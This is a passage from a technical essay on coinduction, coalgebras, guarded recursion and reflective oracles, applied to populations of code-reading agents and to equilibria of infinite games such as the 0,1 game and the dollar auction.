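x = ⟨0, y⟩, y = ⟨1, z⟩, z = ⟨2, x⟩

has one solution, in which x is 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and so on. Infinite systems can work too. For any sequence of numbers f(0), f(1), f(2), …, the equations

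xₙ = ⟨f(n), xₙ₊₁⟩ for every n

have exactly one solution, and x₀ is the sequence itself. Each stream here refers to the next, just as each agent on the endless line does. But each equation supplies a number before it refers onwards, whereas pₙ ↔ pₙ₊₁ supplies nothing. Stream equations that supply nothing go wrong in familiar ways. Zipping two streams means taking entries from them in turn, and every constant stream equals itself zipped with itself, so that equation has infinitely many solutions. An equation that requires the head of a stream to be one greater than itself has none.

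### Least and greatest fixed points

Induction and coinduction can give different answers to the same equations. For a set S of agents, let Φ(S) be the set of agents whose rules tell them to cooperate when the members of S cooperate and nobody else does. A stable outcome is a fixed point of Φ, a set S with Φ(S) = S. If extra cooperators never cause anyone to defect, then by the Knaster-Tarski theorem Φ has a least fixed point, contained in all the others, and a greatest one, which contains all the others. Induction gives the least fixed point and coinduction the greatest. Lescanne, in *Deconstruction of Infinite Extensive Games using Coinduction*, similarly divides games into finite ones, which induction describes, and infinite ones, which need coinduction.

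In the table, every agent copies the next one unless stated otherwise.

| Population | Cooperators in the least fixed point | Cooperators in the greatest fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| Endless line | nobody | everybody |
| Agent 5 always cooperates | agents 0 to 5 | everybody |
| Agent 5 always defects | nobody | agents 6, 7, 8, … |

An agent cooperates in the least fixed point only if following the arrows leads to an unconditional cooperator, and in the greatest fixed point unless following them leads to an unconditional defector. To prove by coinduction that certain agents cooperate, we need only find a set S that contains them and whose members would all cooperate if all of them did (S ⊆ Φ(S)). The set of all agents on the endless line meets this condition.

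The right-hand column agrees with what agents do if they search for proofs about their neighbours, but the two methods disagree about the agents described earlier that first check whether their own number codes a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, no check ever finds one, so Φ, which depends only on what the rules are, is the same as for the original line and its greatest fixed point is universal cooperation. The proof-searching agents all defect, because their choices depend on what PA can prove about the rules.

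When nothing else determines their choice, agents take whichever action we define coinductively, so coinduction is not biased towards cooperation either. If we describe an outcome by its set of defectors instead, the greatest fixed point on the endless line is universal defection.

### Coalgebras, with three small examples

A coalgebra is a set of states X with a map from X to F(X), where F specifies what one step can reveal. For streams of actions, F(X) is {C, D} × X, so each state has an action and a next state. For example, if state a shows C and leads to b, and state b shows D and leads back to a, an observer who starts at a sees C, D, C, D and so on.

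The infinite sequences of Cs and Ds form a coalgebra of the same kind, in which each sequence's observation is its first entry and its successor is the rest. This coalgebra is final, which means that every other coalgebra of this kind has exactly one map into it that preserves observations and successors. In the example, that map sends a to CDCD… and b to DCDC…. By Lambek's lemma, which Abramsky and Zvesper (2010) cite in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, the structure map of a final coalgebra is always a one-to-one correspondence. Here the structure map splits a sequence into its first entry and the rest, so choosing an infinite sequence amounts to choosing one action and another infinite sequence.

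Two states are bisimilar if no series of observations can tell them apart. Suppose another system has four states in a ring, c₁ to c₄, which show C, D, C and D. To prove that a and c₁ are bisimilar, we list the pairs (a, c₁), (b, c₂), (a, c₃) and (b, c₄). We then check that the states in each pair show the same action and lead to another pair on the list, so four checks cover infinitely many observations.

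### Agents as states

No published paper appears to apply coalgebra directly to populations of programs that read one another's code. The nearest work, *A Compositional Coalgebraic Semantics for Strategic Games* (Blumensath and Winschel, 2017), treats games and their players as coalgebras, but its players observe earlier moves instead of source code. The construction below combines this approach with standard theorems.

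Let the states be the agents, and let the map α give each agent's present action and the agents it consults:

α(n) = (action of n, list of agents that n consults).

A list is better than a set because a set ignores repetition. With a set, an agent with three indistinguishable neighbours would look the same as an agent with one, although a rule such as "cooperate if at least two neighbours do" can have them act differently.

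If everyone on the endless line cooperates, then α(n) = (C, n+1) for every n. All the agents are bisimilar to one another, and also to a single agent that cooperates and consults itself. Kramár similarly showed that certain infinite families of modal agents reduce to one finite agent. A parallel in set theory involves a set Ω whose only member is Ω itself. Standard set theory rules out Ω, but under the Anti-Foundation Axiom, which Marco Forti and Furio Honsell formulated in 1983, every diagram of arrows depicts exactly one family of sets, with each point standing for the set of things its arrows lead to. A single point with an arrow to itself depicts Ω. Every point of the endless line also depicts Ω, because assigning Ω to every point satisfies the line's equations and the axiom allows only one solution.

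Bisimilarity ignores differences in source code. So do the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues, which by Theorem 4.8 treat opponents alike if PA proves that those opponents behave alike. Bisimilarity requires only that the agents behave alike, whether or not this is provable. However, α records only what the agents do, not how an agent's action follows from those of the agents it consults.

### Reacting to the previous step

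One way to supply the explanation is to add a delay. Give each agent a starting action, and let it react at every step to what the agents it consults did one step earlier. If aₙ(t) is agent n's action at time t and fₙ is its rule, then

aₙ(t+1) = fₙ(actions at time t of the agents that n consults).

Any such population, however large, has exactly one history, because the starting actions determine time 0 and each rule gives exactly one action at time t+1 once everyone's action at time t is known. In coalgebraic terms, a state is now a complete list of everyone's current actions, and each state has one next state. Because the coalgebra of streams is final, each starting state produces exactly one stream of observations.

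The dependency graph can contain cycles and endless paths, and agents can consult infinitely many others. No single formula has to describe all the rules, and an agent may respond to extra cooperators by defecting. The proof's base case is the first moment in time, not a first or last agent. Blumensath and Winschel define a feedback operation that introduces this kind of delay by storing a process's last output and using it as an input at the next step. They also describe a social game in which friendships form and end during play. A population whose members change whom they consult still has exactly one history, provided the state includes the current dependency graph.

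On an infinite line of copiers, agent 0's action at time t is the starting action of agent t, so a suitable choice of starting actions can give agent 0 any history. Agent 0 settles on an action only if all agents beyond some point start with that action, which is a tail condition.

Now let each agent do the opposite of what the next agent in the line did one step earlier. The table shows the first four agents.

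| Starting actions | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | CCCC… | DDDD… | CCCC… | DDDD… |
| Even-numbered agents cooperate | CDCD… | CDCD… | CDCD… | CDCD… |

If the agents start in agreement, they all keep switching forever. A stable outcome is a state that leads to itself. The line has two, in which cooperators and defectors alternate, but this history never reaches either. The theorem guarantees only that every state leads to some next state, and a ring of three contrarians has no stable outcome. The two states in which everyone agrees lead to each other, and the other six form a single cycle.

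The delay therefore guarantees a history but doesn't answer the original question, because each program in a one-shot game outputs one action, whereas a history contains infinitely many, none of them marked as final. The shared random numbers of Cooper and colleagues in effect select one by giving all the programs the same random time step T. Suppose the contrarians cooperate at T = 0 and otherwise do the opposite of what the next agent does at T − 1. Agent 0 then starts only T further runs along the infinite line. It cooperates whenever T is even, which has probability 1/(2 − ε). This is about 53% for ε = 0.1 and approaches one half as ε shrinks.

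Independent errors have a similar effect. In an example from Blumensath and Winschel, a player copies the other's previous action with probability 2/3 and otherwise does the opposite. If everyone on the endless line did this, agent 0's action at time t would match agent t's starting action with probability ½ + ½(⅓)ᵗ, which is about 50.2% after five steps. Each agent's probability of cooperating therefore approaches one half, even though its actions keep changing.

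### The later modality

Programming languages need a way to tell which circular definitions are safe. A simple check accepts a definition if every reference to the object being defined comes directly after a newly supplied entry. Palombi and Sterling (2022), in *Classifying Topoi in Synthetic Guarded Domain Theory*, call such checks brittle. The equations

x = ⟨1, zip(x, y)⟩, y = ⟨0, zip(y, x)⟩

have exactly one solution, in which x begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. But x and y also occur inside zip, and a check of the text alone cannot tell whether this is safe. With a different function it might not be. The equation x = ⟨1, tail(x)⟩ looks much the same, yet every stream that starts with 1 satisfies it.

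Hiroshi Nakano solved this problem with the later modality, ▷. A value of type ▷A is a value of type A that becomes available one step later. The type of integer streams becomes

Stream ≅ ℤ × ▷Stream,

so the head is available now and the tail one step later. In *x* = ⟨1, tail(*x*)⟩, the tail of *x* would have to be available a step too soon, so the types rule the definition out.

*Sequent Calculus in the Topos of Trees* (Clouston and Goré, 2015) describes a mathematical model of this idea. In the topos of trees, an object A is a series of sets A₁, A₂, A₃, …, with a map from each later set to the one before it. We can think of Aᵢ as the set of descriptions available after i steps. For streams of actions, Aᵢ contains the sequences of i actions, and each map deletes the last action. The object ▷A is the same series delayed by one step, with a set containing a single blank element in first place.

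By the guarded fixed point theorem, every function f from ▷A to A has exactly one fixed point. Applying f to the blank element gives x₁, applying f to x₁ gives x₂, and so on. No step leaves any choice, so the fixed point is unique. The functions of the topos must treat longer and shorter descriptions consistently, so each new description extends the last.

The theorem covers a whole infinite population at once. If sₙ is the history of agent n on the contrarian line, then

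sₙ = ⟨C, opposite of sₙ₊₁⟩ for every n,

with sₙ₊₁ available one step later. The only solution is C, D, C, D and so on for everyone. If the agents instead copy their neighbours' actions at the same moment, there is no delay and the theorem no longer applies. Any history will then do, as long as all the agents share it.

Statements can also hold "one step later". In the topos of trees, the truth value of a statement is the number of steps for which it holds, and a statement is true if it holds for ever, with value ∞. If p has a finite value, then ▷p holds for exactly one step more. Let each agent's rule be

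pₙ ↔ ▷pₙ₊₁ for every n.

The value of p₀ is then at least 1, 2, 3 and so on, so it must be ∞. The same is true for every agent further along the line, so everyone cooperates. If the line instead ends in DefectBot at agent N, the value of p₀ is N, which matches the N worlds in which agent 0 cooperated under proof search.

This argument uses the rules one at a time and needs no uniform description, so ▷ cannot be the same operator as □. *Constructive Modalities with Provability Smack* (Litak 2017) places GL and the logic of the topos in one family, but the topos satisfies a stronger form of Löb's axiom, (▷p → p) → p.

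Delays are harder to remove than to add. Palombi and Sterling note that ▷ alone does not let a program return the first n entries of a stream, because each entry after the first arrives one step later than the one before. Robert Atkey and Conor McBride solved this by adding clocks, each of which measures time separately. If a delayed value exists on every clock, a program can remove the delay. Without clocks, an agent can react to another agent's history as it unfolds, but it cannot look up a later action at the current step.

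### Cantor's obstacle to a set of all agents

So far each agent has consulted a fixed list of others. An agent that reads source code also needs a policy for any opponent it might meet, including a copy of itself. If X is the set of agents, a policy is a function from X to {C, D}. Ideally, X would contain an agent for every policy, but Cantor's diagonal argument shows that this is impossible.

| | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot | Against FairBot |
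|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | D | D | D |
| CooperateBot | C | C | C |
| FairBot | D | C | C |
| Contrary policy | C | D | D |

The contrary policy cooperates with each agent that defects against its own copy and defects against every other agent. It differs from DefectBot's policy in the first column, from CooperateBot's in the second and from FairBot's in the third. A fourth agent could not follow the policy towards all four agents, because it would have to cooperate with its own copy if and only if it defected against that copy. The same argument works for an infinite set of agents.

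Abramsky and Zvesper derive Cantor's result from a lemma that F. William Lawvere published in 1969. Let V be the set of possible answers, and suppose X contains an agent for every function from X to V. Then any function g from V to V leaves some answer unchanged. One such function from X to V is the policy of answering each agent y with g(y's answer to itself). Some agent x follows this policy, so x's answer to itself equals g of that answer. But if the answers are C and D, swapping them leaves neither unchanged, so no such X can exist. A theory of all agents must therefore leave out some policies or change what counts as an answer.

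### Computable programs and guarded agents

Limiting the policies to computable ones removes the contradiction. Every computable policy has a program, including the contrary one, which runs its opponent on the opponent's own text and does the opposite. Given its own text, this program keeps running itself and never halts. If we require every program to halt, the problem returns. Eisenstat (2017) recalls in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* that no computable function that always gives an answer can reproduce every other such function. A finite set of programs that all halt avoids this but leaves out most policies. For example, the eight programs in the main experiment of Duclaux and colleagues can follow at most eight of the 256 possible policies towards one another.

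Guarded definitions keep the contrary agent and ensure that it always responds. In the following worked example, an agent receives its opponent one step later and replies with a stream of actions:

Agent ≅ (▷Agent → Stream of actions).

A guarded equation of this kind has exactly one solution, up to relabelling, which one can build in stages:

| Steps | Agents that differ by then | What the latest action can depend on |
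|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | nothing |
| 2 | 8 | which of the 2 the opponent is |
| 3 | 2,048 | which of the 8 the opponent is |

After two steps, for example, there are eight possible agents, because there are two possible first actions and four ways for the second action to depend on the opponent's first. The contrary agent starts with C and then, one step late, does the opposite of what its opponent does against its own copy. When it meets its own copy, it alternates between C and D forever, like the contrarian line, so it never contradicts itself but also never settles on one answer.

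### Types, beliefs and the Brandenburger-Keisler paradox

Economists met the same obstacle when they tried to describe what players believe about one another. John Harsanyi observed in 1967 that games with incomplete information seem to lead to an infinite regress of expectations about expectations. He solved this by giving each player a type. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Universal Harsanyi type spaces* explains, each of Ann's types is a probability distribution over the states of the world and Bob's types, and each of Bob's is a distribution over the states and Ann's types. The definition is circular, much like a system of stream equations. A universal type space would contain exactly one copy of every possible type, but it is not obvious that such a space exists, because there might be too many types to form a set.

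Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet constructed a universal space for probabilistic beliefs, and Larry Moss and Ignacio Viglizzo later recast the construction in terms of final coalgebras. By Lambek's lemma, each permitted belief about the other player corresponds to exactly one type. Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler showed that some restriction on beliefs is necessary, because a space cannot contain every belief that one can describe in the ordinary language of logic.

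Their paradox needs two notions, belief and assumption. In a given state, Ann considers certain states of Bob possible. She believes a statement if it holds in all of them, and she assumes it if it also holds in no other state of Bob. Abramsky and Zvesper give the following version of the argument.

1. Call a state of Ann's "recognised" if in it she considers possible some state of Bob's in which he considers her state possible.
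2. Suppose Ann has a state x in which she believes that Bob assumes she is in an unrecognised state, and in which she considers at least one of his states possible. In each of those states, Bob then considers exactly Ann's unrecognised states possible.
3. If x is unrecognised, Bob considers it possible in those states, so x is recognised.
4. If x is recognised, Bob considers it possible in one of those states. But he considers only unrecognised states possible there, so x is unrecognised.

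No such state x can exist. Abramsky and Zvesper show that Lawvere's lemma covers this argument too. They also extend it to longer chains in which one agent believes that a second believes, and so on, until the last assumes something about the first. The obstacle therefore applies to groups of any finite size.

They avoid it by limiting which sets of states a player can assume. Suppose Ann and Bob each have two strategies. Ann can have four beliefs about Bob's strategy alone, one for each set of strategies she might consider possible. Bob likewise has four possible beliefs about Ann's strategy, which makes eight combinations of his strategy and belief. Ann can therefore have 2⁸ = 256 beliefs about those combinations, and at the next level there are 2⁵¹². Continuing this process indefinitely gives the final coalgebra. If players can assume only finite sets of states, one infinite series of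 levels is not enough, and a second has to follow it. For a suitable family of sets in a topological space, one series is enough.

Brandenburger and Keisler had already built a topological model that allows "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes", but not unrestricted negation. Without negation, every operation definable on statements preserves the order from false to true, so the Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees fixed points where the paradox would otherwise arise. As a result, the model lacks some describable beliefs, including the state of belief that corresponds to the contrary program and the contrary guarded agent. By contrast, the program does exist, though it may not return an answer, and the guarded agent answers but never settles.

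A type also determines less than a program does. In Abramsky and Zvesper's models, a player's state consists of a type and a strategy, and any type can occur with any strategy, so a complete space of beliefs does not determine what any player does.

### Probabilities as answers

Lawvere's lemma rules out a complete set of agents only if some function changes every answer. Swapping C and D does this, but replacing a probability p of cooperating with 1 − p leaves ½ unchanged, and every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. Garrabrant (2017), in *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*, therefore asks for a space of agents that contains one for every continuous policy, where a policy assigns each opponent a probability of cooperating with it. A slightly stronger condition would also guarantee a "true" FairBot, which always cooperates with the same probability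 as its opponent, and an UnfairBot, which cooperates with probability 1 minus its opponent's. When these two met, each would cooperate with probability ½.

In *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, McCallum (2020) tries to prove that no space meets even the weaker condition, but the proof has a gap. It needs a model of RCA₀, a weak system of arithmetic, that contains a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself with no fixed point in the model. No such model exists, because RCA₀ proves the intermediate value theorem, which gives every such function a fixed point, although functions of the required kind do exist on a square. The argument therefore does not settle whether Garrabrant's space exists.

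## Equilibria of games that never end, analysed by coinduction

The coalgebras of the previous section describe what agents do, but not whether any agent would gain by doing something else. Researchers have applied coinduction to incentives most fully in infinite sequential games, where players take turns, possibly forever. The players see every move so far, but do not read one another's code and may not know one another's plans. A test for equilibrium nevertheless takes every player's whole strategy as given, including plans for situations that never arise.

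### Infinite games and strategy profiles

Backward induction finds the best choices in a finite game with turns by starting from the last turn. An endless game, like the endless line, has no last member to start from, so *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games* (Lescanne, 2011) defines games coinductively. A game is either an ending, which gives every player a payoff, or a turn, which consists of a player and two further games, one for each of that player's choices. This definition covers only finite games if read inductively, but the coinductive reading also includes games with endless branches. A strategy profile is a game with one choice marked at every turn. *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting* (Abramsky and Winschel, 2018) treats games and profiles as final coalgebras, so any system of equations of the right form,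 even an infinite one, defines exactly one game or profile.

Lescanne's simplest example, the 0,1 game, needs two equations:

G = ⟨Alice, (0, 1), H⟩
H = ⟨Bob, (1, 0), G⟩

The first entry is the player whose turn it is. The second gives the payoffs to Alice and Bob if that player stops, and the third is the game that follows if the player continues. Whoever stops first gets 0 and the other player gets 1.

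A Nash equilibrium of a game with turns can depend on an empty threat. *Infinite Horizon Extensive Form Games, Coalgebraically* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which firm A decides whether to enter firm B's market. If A stays out, A gets 1 and B gets 5. If A enters, B can accommodate, which gives each firm 2, or fight, which gives each 0. A staying out while B plans to fight is a Nash equilibrium, but the threat is empty because B would do better to accommodate if A did enter. Reinhard Selten's subgame perfect equilibrium, introduced in 1965, excludes such threats by requiring the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every turn onwards, including turns that play never reaches.

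The coinductive version of this requirement has no base case. A profile is subgame perfect if the choice at its first turn gives the player at least as much as the other choice would, and the profiles that follow both choices are also subgame perfect. Subgame perfection is the greatest fixed point of this definition, which amounts to checking the payoff comparison at every turn. Abramsky and Winschel write "at every turn" with a box, which does not stand for provability here.

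Payoffs exist only at endings, so these comparisons make sense only if play ends. A profile is weakly convergent if play that follows it from the first turn ends, and strongly convergent if the same is true from every turn. Suppose Alice stops at her first turn, but both players would always continue afterwards. Play ends at once, so the profile is weakly convergent, but continuing would give Alice no payoff to compare with her payoff from stopping. Lescanne, Abramsky and Winschel therefore accept only strongly convergent profiles as subgame perfect equilibria.

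### The 0,1 game

Suppose Alice always stops and Bob always continues. Alice gets 0 by stopping at any of her turns. If she continued, Bob would continue too and she would stop at her next turn, so she would still get 0. Bob gets 1 by continuing, because Alice then stops, but would get 0 by stopping. Neither can do better at any turn, so this profile is an equilibrium, and so is the one with the roles reversed.

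There are other equilibria. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when one player always continues and the other stops at infinitely many turns. Strong convergence requires infinitely many stops in total. If both players stopped at some turns, one of them would at some point stop when the other was due to stop next, and could have got 1 by continuing.

If both players always continue, play never ends, so the profile is not an equilibrium. Lescanne nevertheless calls this escalation rational by a weaker test, which *The risk of divergence* (Lescanne, 2015) states precisely. Each choice along the path of play must be the first move of some equilibrium of the game that remains. Continuing passes this test for Alice because it begins the equilibrium in which Bob always stops, and for Bob because it begins the one in which Alice always stops. Every choice in the endless play therefore passes, so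 the play as a whole counts as rational. But the equilibrium that justifies the choice changes from turn to turn, and each player continues because of a belief that the other will stop, which is false every time.

Finite versions give different answers. Suppose the game ends after some fixed turn, and if the last player continues on that turn, the payoffs are the same as if the other player had stopped on the next one.

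| Version | Equilibria | Payoffs (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice has the last turn | Alice always continues, Bob does anything | (1, 0) |
| Bob has the last turn | Bob always continues, Alice does anything | (0, 1) |
| No last turn | one always continues, the other stops infinitely often | (1, 0) or (0, 1) |

However long the game is, the player with the last turn wins, just as the last agent on a finite line determines what all the others do. Adding one turn reverses the result, so the finite versions do not approach a single answer. As Lescanne points out, the only profile that agrees with both kinds of finite version, whichever player has the last turn, has both players always continue, and this is not an equilibrium of the endless game.

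### The dollar auction

Martin Shubik introduced the dollar auction in 1971 as a model of escalation. Two players take turns to raise their bids for a prize, and the loser also has to pay. In Abramsky and Winschel's version the prize is worth r, and the game in round n is

Gₙ = ⟨Alice, (−n, r − n), Hₙ⟩
Hₙ = ⟨Bob, (r − n, −n), Gₙ₊₁⟩.

Suppose r is 100 and the players have reached round 300. A player who stops now loses 300. A player who continues loses about 200 if the other gives up immediately afterwards. Both players have long been certain to lose money, but each still has a reason to continue if the other is about to stop.

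If r is greater than 1, there are exactly two equilibria. In each, one player always stops and the other always continues. A player who will be the first to stop should do so at once, because waiting only adds to the cost. So if both players stopped at some turns, there would be two consecutive turns at which they would both stop, and the first player to stop could win the prize by bidding once more instead.

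The same reasoning rules out the profile in which both players always give up. Lescanne's first paper on the subject, *Deconstruction of Infinite Extensive Games using Coinduction*, had called it an equilibrium. Lescanne reports that he believed this until he tried and failed to prove it in the proof assistant Coq, and that he then proved the opposite.

According to Lescanne, earlier writers cut the auction off at some limit and concluded that rational players would never start bidding. That conclusion depends on who reaches the limit first. If the limit forces Alice to stop first, Bob has a reason to continue at every earlier turn, so Alice can only lose by bidding and never starts. If it forces Bob to stop first, Alice bids and Bob gives up immediately. Each finite auction has only one of these equilibria, but the endless auction has both, so each player can find an equilibrium that justifies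 continuing.

Endless play sometimes fails Lescanne's test. In an infinite version of the centipede game, Alice starts with two piles of 4 coins and 1 coin. A player can take the larger pile and leave the smaller one to the opponent, or push both across the table, which doubles them. If Alice takes, she gets 4. If she pushes and Bob takes, she gets 2. The last player to push before someone takes always loses out in this way, so in the only equilibrium both players take at every turn. Endless pushing therefore fails the test, even though the piles would grow without limit.

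### Predicate coinduction and single deviations

Proving that an infinite profile is an equilibrium seems to require infinitely many checks. Abramsky and Winschel avoid this with a rule they call predicate coinduction, which works for any profile defined by a system of equations:

1. Unfold each equation some number of times and treat everything beyond that as unknown.
2. Show that the result has the desired property whatever the unknown part may be.
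3. Conclude that the property holds at every turn of the actual profile.

In the 0,1 game, the profile in which Alice always stops and Bob always continues has the equations

S = ⟨Alice stops, (0, 1), T⟩
T = ⟨Bob continues, (1, 0), S⟩.

Two unfoldings are enough to show strong convergence, because S ends immediately and T ends one turn later. Three are enough to compare the payoffs, which gives 0 ≥ 0 for Alice and 1 ≥ 0 for Bob. The dollar auction has two equations for every n, but one calculation with n as a variable covers them all. If Alice always stops and Bob always continues, Alice's comparison is −n ≥ −(n + 1), and Bob's is r − (n + 1) ≥ −n, which holds exactly when r ≥ 1.

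The rule is valid because the actual profile is one of the possibilities for the unknown part. Unfolding the actual profile gives the same profile, so S and T both have the property. Every turn of the game starts a copy of S or T. The rule proves nothing about the endless line of copiers, because their equations never reveal an action.

Abramsky and Winschel also prove a one-deviation principle. A strongly convergent profile is subgame perfect if and only if no player, at any turn, can gain by changing only the choice at that turn. The usual proof for infinite games assumes that the distant future has very little effect on payoffs. Discounting ensures this by multiplying a payoff t rounds away by δᵗ, for some δ between 0 and 1. Abramsky and Winschel do not need this assumption, but their definition of subgame perfection already examines one turn at a time.

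### Payoffs for endless play

The restriction to strongly convergent profiles excludes every infinitely repeated game, because play never ends. *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* (Ghani, Kupke and colleagues, 2017) removes this restriction by assigning payoffs to infinite sequences of moves. It uses open games, which can be combined into larger games, and constructs the infinite repetition of a one-round game as a final coalgebra. A strategy for the repeated game assigns a next-round strategy to every finite list of past moves. It is an equilibrium if its first round is an equilibrium of the one-round game, with later payoffs included, and if the strategy that remains after every possible first round is also an equilibrium. Equilibrium is again defined as a greatest fixed point, for any payoff function on infinite plays, so no particular form of discounting is built in.

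As a worked example, take the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, repeated forever with discount factor δ. Each player cooperates until someone defects, and defects from then on. There are infinitely many possible histories but only two situations to check:

- If nobody has defected, cooperating gives 2 in every round, worth 2/(1 − δ) in total. Defecting gives 3 now and 1 in every later round, worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if δ is at least 1/2.
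- If somebody has defected, defecting gives 1 now and cooperating gives 0, with the same payoffs afterwards, so defecting is better.

Capucci and colleagues extend the coalgebraic treatment of games with turns in the same way, and dispute part of what Abramsky and Winschel say about single deviations. Abramsky and Winschel's definition of subgame perfect equilibrium covers only one change of choice at a time. The usual definition also requires the equilibrium to withstand a player who changes many choices at once, perhaps infinitely many. Capucci and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if payoffs are continuous at infinity, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a number n such that any two plays with the same first n moves give each player payoffs less than ε apart. Discounted repeated games meet this condition.

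A one-player game shows why some such condition is necessary. At every turn the player can either stop and get 0 or continue, and a player who continues forever gets 1. Under the strategy of always stopping, no single change helps, because a player who continues once will stop at the next turn and still get 0. Continuing forever is better, but it requires infinitely many changes. The payoffs are not continuous at infinity, since the player gets 0 however late they stop but gets 1 if they never stop.

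The disagreement concerns only deviations after which play never ends. If play does end, only finitely many of the deviation's changes affect the result, and Capucci and colleagues show that whenever a deviation with finitely many changes is profitable, some deviation with a single change is too. Abramsky and Winschel's principle therefore needs no discounting as long as endless play has no payoff.

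Games played on graphs also assign payoffs directly to infinite plays. According to *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations* (2026), some of these games divide plays into wins and losses, while others give each play a number, such as a long-run average. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) credits Michael Ummels and Erich Grädel with proving that subgame perfect equilibria exist when the objectives are ω-regular, meaning that a finite automaton can check them. One such objective is to visit a certain position infinitely often. These objectives are usually not continuous at infinity, so checking single deviations may not be enough to identify an equilibrium even when one exists.

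### Is it rational to play forever?

One can object that Lescanne's argument for escalation relies on play that never reaches a payoff. The objection is strongest against the first version of the argument, in *Deconstruction*, which defines a Nash equilibrium by a condition that applies only if the profile leads to an ending. A profile that never ends satisfies this condition vacuously, so Lescanne counted endless bidding as an equilibrium. The same reasoning would make endless play an equilibrium of any game that allows it. Lescanne also applied it to the centipede game, where a player could stop at any time and take a pile of coins.

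Lescanne gives three reasons for assigning no payoff to endless play. If players are computing machines, they cannot compute the result of a play that never ends. A sensible value also does not always exist, since Alice's available payoffs along the 0,1 game alternate between 0 and 1 and have no limit. Finally, Lescanne doubts that anyone would change strategy for a payoff due in infinitely many years.

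Capucci and colleagues do assign a value in the dollar auction. Each bid in their version costs 10 cents, so bidding forever costs both players an infinite amount. Endless bidding is then not a Nash equilibrium, because either player would do better to stop. But it passes Lescanne's later test, because the two equilibria in which one player always gives up remain, and each choice to continue belongs to one of them. The later test has a different weakness, which concerns the players' expectations. Abramsky and Winschel point out that once both players have continued for one round, they know they are not in an equilibrium, since in either equilibrium one of them would have stopped. They recommend a model that includes the players' beliefs, such as Harsanyi's types. In the 0,1 game the players can't learn this in any finite number of turns, because "stops infinitely often" is a tail condition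 and the player who will eventually stop may not have done so yet.

Lescanne replies more broadly that escalation is rational when resources are infinite and irrational when they are finite. *Dependent Types for Extensive Games* adds that resources need not be infinite, as long as the players believe they are. Lescanne sees the same pattern in speculative bubbles, citing the mathematician John Allen Paulos, who kept buying WorldCom shares as their price fell from $47 to $5. On this view, players who notice that they are escalating should give up their belief in unlimited resources.

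Unlimited resources explain why nothing forces the players to stop, but not why a player who has wrongly predicted a thousand times that the other will give up should keep expecting it. The test is also very easy to pass. *Dependent Types for Extensive Games* includes a version of the 0,1 game in which the payoffs are "yin" and "yang" and neither player prefers one to the other. Endless play passes there too, although neither player hopes to gain anything by continuing. Lescanne's results thus show that players can continue forever with every choice belonging to some equilibrium, but not that continuing forever is a good strategy.

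### From turns to source code

The method of checking an infinite profile locally also applies to populations of programs. If the agents follow a common pattern, one calculation with the agent's number as a variable can cover all of them, just as one calculation covered every round of the dollar auction. This works even if there is no last agent. Abramsky and Winschel's definitions allow any number of players, although their examples have two.

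Self-reference through source code does not fit this framework. When a player in a sequential game changes one choice, the rest of the strategy profile stays the same, so the game tree shows the payoff of the deviation. In a program game, a player changes an action by submitting a different program, and the other programs may react to it. The payoff of a turn in a sequential game also depends only on later turns, whereas programs can consult one another in a circle.

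Treating the other players' actions as fixed can therefore lead a check to reject a program equilibrium or accept a pair of programs that isn't one. When two CliqueBots play the Prisoner's Dilemma, their mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium, but the check would reject it because defecting against a fixed cooperator gives a higher payoff. When DefectBot plays CliqueBot, both defect, and the check would accept the pair because cooperating with a fixed defector gives 0 instead of 1. But the player who submitted DefectBot could have submitted CliqueBot and got 2.

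## Letting answers be random: reflective oracles

No device can correctly predict the output of every program if programs can consult the device. Someone could write a program that looks up its own predicted output and does the opposite, returning 0 if the prediction is 1 and 1 if the prediction is 0.

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) find the same contradiction in matching pennies. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other, and the first wants the coins to match while the second wants them to differ. If the first is going to play heads, the second will play tails, but then the first would have foreseen this and played tails too. More computing power does not help. A halting oracle, which determines whether any ordinary program ever halts, would let a player predict ordinary programs, but not an opponent that also has a halting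 oracle.

Agents that search for proofs avoid the contradiction because PA does not prove every truth about them. Fallenstein and colleagues' reflective oracles still make a prediction for every program, but they predict probabilities and answer some questions at random.

### The definition

A probabilistic oracle machine is a program that can toss coins and put questions to an oracle O. Each question is a pair (M, p), where M is another such machine and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. It means "does M output 1 with probability greater than p?", and M may itself use O. The oracle is reflective if it meets these conditions for every M that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1:

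- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O always answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, O always answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may answer yes with any probability from 0 to 1.

Each call to the oracle is independent of the others, even when the question is the same.

Now let M query the oracle with the question (M, ½) about itself and output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were greater than ½, x would have to be 1, which makes 1 − x equal to 0. If 1 − x were less than ½, x would have to be 0, which makes 1 − x equal to 1. So x must be ½, and every reflective oracle must answer this question with a fair coin toss, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes. It still answers other questions about M without randomness. For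 example, it always answers yes when asked whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.4.

A contrary program can use a different threshold p in its question:

| Threshold p | Probability that the oracle answers yes | Probability that M outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

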